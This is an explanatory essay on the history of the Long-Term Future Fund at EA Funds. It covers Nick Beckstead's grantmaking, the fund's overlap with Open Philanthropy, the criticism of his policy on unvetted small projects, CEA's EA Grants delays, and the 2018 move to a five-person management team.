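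As evidence of the overlap, the commenter cited two grants that Beckstead had investigated for Open Philanthropy, $3.75 million to MIRI and $2.7 million to CEA. Both figures are right. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) confirms his role and the amount for MIRI, which covered three years from October 2017. The CEA grant was £2 million, or $2,688,000, and Open Philanthropy again lists him as the investigator. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)* (2018) dates it to June 2018, weeks before he recommended his last grants from the funds. Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI was nearly eight times what MIRI got from the Long-Term Future Fund, and its grant to CEA was twelve times what CEA got from both funds together.

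Investigators at Open Philanthropy needed approval from the executive director and the president for even very small grants. But Beckstead seems to have had little trouble persuading them. He wrote on 23 July that he had made few grants from the funds mainly because Open Philanthropy could make most of the grants he wanted.

The claim about unspent money also looks broadly right. According to EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?*, Open Philanthropy had around $10 billion available and gave away about $100 million in 2016, a rate at which the money would last a century. In March 2018 it gave CEA $5 million for Carl Shulman, one of its advisers, to grant at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund* (2018) explains that it hoped he could find outstanding grants that its own staff could not. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund,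 by contrast, were outsiders giving their money to a member of that staff to distribute.

Not every fund run by an Open Philanthropy employee was redundant. Bollard worked there too, but another commenter guessed that he often had further grants he wanted to make, and that Beckstead could more often get his own grants approved. The argument that Beckstead's fund was redundant depends on how much Open Philanthropy would give at his request.

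### Larger grants than Open Philanthropy would make

In his statement in the August update from the Centre for Effective Altruism, Beckstead said that Open Philanthropy had supported every group he recommended but had given each one less than he wanted. He had mainly wanted to increase the size of his grants in effective altruism and global catastrophic risks while at Open Philanthropy, but could not. He called this a large part of the reason for his final choices.

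MIRI's case supports Beckstead. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Spread evenly, its grant came to $1.25 million a year, which was 45% of MIRI's projected spending for 2018 and 33% of its actual spending. The case is weaker for CEA. Open Philanthropy had planned to renew its support with $1.25 million to $2.5 million and gave slightly more than $2.5 million, though Beckstead may still have thought it too little.

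Open Philanthropy had also settled both grants before the fund paid out, so the fund's money could only have reduced later grants. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 in 2019 and has not said whether MIRI's larger reserves affected the amount.

So the donations probably added to what the four organisations received, and the claim that an extra dollar changed nothing is too strong. But Beckstead's reply is a much weaker argument for having a separate fund. Donors were adding to grants from a funder that had plenty of money and had chosen not to give more itself. If Open Philanthropy held back only to keep charities from depending on it, small donors were the right people to fill the gap. But if it thought the extra money would do more good elsewhere, they were paying for something that a better-informed funder had decided not to fund.

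Beckstead did not say which it was, and Open Philanthropy's reasoning about MIRI is consistent with both. Open Philanthropy wanted to pay only half the budget, and it was still sceptical of MIRI's research. It had increased its support largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher reviewed one result very positively, and it now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable.

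Even the benefit of having a second funder was partly nominal. The critic had pointed out in 2017 that the funds replaced many people's separate decisions with one made by an Open Philanthropy employee. Donors could stop giving if they disliked the results, but they did not provide a second opinion about MIRI.

By August CEA had lowered its expectations of the funds. It had assumed that managers would easily find grants that their employers were reluctant to make but that were as good as the ones their employers did make. This had not always been true. CEA still recommended the funds to people who wanted to save time, but it now thought that donors who knew the community well could plausibly do better themselves, especially if they knew of an early-stage project through their contacts.

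It is harder to say what the donors would otherwise have done with their money. Gaensbauer wrote in July that many would very likely have given to new projects. Two weeks later he thought the money would probably have gone to much the same charities Beckstead chose, since these were the obvious ones. He had no data for either guess. If the second is right, the fund would seem slow and unnecessary but not harmful.

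### The case against unvetted projects

In his April 2018 update Beckstead told donors that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two. He lacked the time to vet them properly. He was less worried about wasting money than about three ways in which a badly vetted project could set back the others:

- It might represent important ideas poorly.
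- It might fail but stay around too long, keeping a better project from taking its place.
- It might do some other kind of harm.

He therefore rarely gave such proposals much thought unless someone he trusted strongly recommended them. Both of his earlier grants fit that rule. He knew BERI's founder, and MacAskill had vouched for the applicant in Sweden.

A commenter on Gaensbauer's post found the policy troubling. Beckstead had written that his grantees were much less short of money than before, so the commenter thought it very unlikely that they would use the next dollar better than a new group would. The commenter also argued that anyone too busy to evaluate projects should either not run the fund or pay others to evaluate them, and that it "smacks of hubris" to assume that a small new organisation would do net harm because it represented the ideas imperfectly or didn't disappear soon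 enough.

That last charge is unfair, because Beckstead's claim was about projects nobody had checked. A poor first attempt to introduce officials to AI risk, for example, could make them less willing to listen the next time. The worry that failed projects will linger is less convincing when the grant lasts a year or two, since the funder can decline to renew it.

The commenter was right about time, however. Beckstead's argument is a good reason for a busy manager to turn down small projects, but the problem was his lack of time, not the projects themselves. CEA could have solved it by finding someone else to vet them, which it later did.

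### What the web page told donors

Gaensbauer also thought that Beckstead's policy contradicted the fund's own web page. The page's reasons not to donate included a preference for established organisations, because the manager had a record of funding newer ones and the trend was "likely to continue" if promising opportunities kept appearing.

Beckstead replied on 2 August that the fund had never had such a focus. The main description said only that the fund would support organisations working on humanity's long-term prospects, and the page listed the variety of groups he had funded before. He thought the natural reading was that donors were giving him money to distribute at his discretion. Still, he regretted the wording and called it an error he had failed to catch. He had meant to warn people that he might fund many new organisations, and said "may" would have been better than "likely".

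He also explained why he now favoured established groups over new ones, having been undecided in 2017. Since then, CEA had started EA Grants, and he had come across fewer new organisations he wanted to fund than he expected. Open Philanthropy's grants to established groups had also grown faster than he expected. He acknowledged that this was a reason to favour new groups, but thought the other two reasons outweighed it.

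His reading of the page is reasonable, since a warning about new organisations is not a promise to fund them. But the warning also affected who gave, because it gave people who wanted to support MIRI or CEA a reason to donate elsewhere. Those who stayed had accepted, or wanted, grants to newer organisations. Neither he nor CEA corrected the page when his April update made it out of date.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's later account lends some support to Gaensbauer. In *Mistakes we've made*, CEA says it originally hoped that EA Funds would, among other things, fund small, new projects, but that some funds did not consider them because the managers lacked capacity.

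### Leaving small projects to EA Grants and BERI

Beckstead wanted EA Grants and BERI to fund small projects, because both would have more time to vet them. He expected that, as these programmes matured, most apparent funding gaps would reflect disagreement with the grantmakers' taste rather than a lack of money.

This was a sensible plan if both programmes were open. BERI had asked for proposals in June 2018. Beckstead acknowledged in July that EA Grants was closed to public applications, but he hoped it would open a round soon.

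In its first round, in 2017, EA Grants allocated £369,924 of a £500,000 budget, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) *Effective Altruism Grants project update*. CEA then planned to spend about £2 million in 2018 and take applications all year. Open Philanthropy's June grant was meant to support EA Grants in particular, according to CEA's *Open Philanthropy Project grant renewal*, so Beckstead had helped to fund the programme to which he was sending applicants.

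But CEA kept announcing open rounds that did not happen. It raised expectations of them in February, April and August 2018, and later admitted that this had misled people about whether the community needed other sources of funding. Donors and other grantmakers had less reason to step in while they believed a large round was coming.

EA Grants did pay out some money that year, through a round based on referrals, which one commenter later put at about $850,000, and another round in September. But referrals favour people with the right contacts, who were also the most likely to reach Beckstead. In the spring or summer of 2018, an unknown applicant could not get EA Grants or Beckstead to consider their project.

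The programme made only 11 grants, totalling $199,862, in 2019 and early 2020, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* (2020), and then stopped considering new ones. The centre's *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program* acknowledges "significant harm through delays and poor communication". The staff member who had taken over the programme thought small projects might have needed feedback and support even more than money.

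### Beckstead's resignation

On 23 July, Beckstead wrote that a change of manager was only being considered. He had already agreed with CEA to leave after that month's grants, and the search for successors had begun two months earlier. He mentioned neither fact, which left him open to criticism. One critic accused him of an apparent reluctance to hand over the fund, and others debated whether the movement had anyone else qualified to run it.

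When Beckstead eventually explained the change, he conceded much of the overlap argument. He had found fewer grants that Open Philanthropy wouldn't make than he expected, and thought his extra time was better spent on his main job. He wrote that the funds should go to managers "who can't make most of their grants through other means". New managers would also bring other perspectives and gain experience.

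### Five managers instead of one

In October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism put a team in charge of the Long-Term Future Fund. Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who split his time between MIRI and his home in Melbourne, chaired the team. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation.

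CEA gave four reasons for using teams. A team could put more work into finding and vetting grants and publish fuller explanations. It would bring a wider range of views and contacts, and more members of the movement would learn how to make grants.

The team would make grants three times a year, in November, February and June. As recently as August, CEA had argued that managers should make grants when good opportunities arose rather than on a fixed schedule. CEA called the new arrangement a pilot, which it would review after the June 2019 round. It kept Hassenfeld as sole manager of his fund as a kind of control group.

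CEA thought the largest risk was that a team would fail to agree. When a commenter suggested in 2017 pairing each manager with somebody from outside Open Philanthropy, a staff member raised the related worry that people who need a consensus often settle on safe choices.

The team's first round offers some evidence on whether Beckstead had overlooked good projects. Although the team took applications for only a short time, it received more than 50 from smaller projects. It would have been interested in giving them about $250,000, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018). That is more than a quarter of what Beckstead had just paid to established organisations.

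The team guessed that it could find about $800,000 worth of such projects a year. If they made up 40% of its grants, it could comfortably give away $2 million a year in total. These figures are rough because the team had not evaluated many of the applications properly, and a first call may bring in a backlog of ideas that later calls do not.

It paid out only $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 it had:

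- $21,000 for a summer school on AI safety
- $20,000 for an online forecasting community
- about $4,500 for an informal meeting on AI safety at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference
- $40,000 to MIRI
- $10,000 to Ought, a non-profit working on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend)

Small projects received less than a fifth of the money the team thought such projects could use. The five-person team blamed a lack of time to evaluate them, the same limit Beckstead had faced. The largest grant went to MIRI, where the chair spent part of his time, and the payout report does not record whether he took part in that decision.

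In an annual review of AI alignment charities published that winter, the reviewer doubted that new managers would solve the underlying problem. The reviewer argued that Beckstead had presumably come across plenty of possible grants in his work, and would have made them if the fund really had a lower bar than Open Philanthropy. A commenter replied that the new managers probably had no other large pool of money that was easier to use. The reviewer rightly called this a good point. Beckstead could take a promising idea to Open Philanthropy and leave the fund untouched, whereas his successors had to use the fund. He had also stopped reading unsolicited proposals, so he may never have seen many of the projects the team found.

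EA Funds reported $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients for the April 2019 round, which followed an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Eighteen recipients were individuals or smaller projects, and the other three were CFAR, MIRI and Ought.

| Round | Total | Established organisations | Individuals and smaller projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $917,002 | 100% | 0% |
| November 2018 | $95,500 | 52% | 48% |
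| April 2019 | $875,150 | 29% | 71% |

### The fund and Open Philanthropy since then

By 2023 the fund overlapped with Open Philanthropy again, in a different form. Its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy, which had supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget. calebp (2023) announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that she would step down that October to separate the fund from Open Philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

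According to EA Funds' *Help Center*, which has a 2026 copyright date, the platform still receives additional money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The notice covers EA Funds as a whole and does not show how much of this money, if any, goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund.
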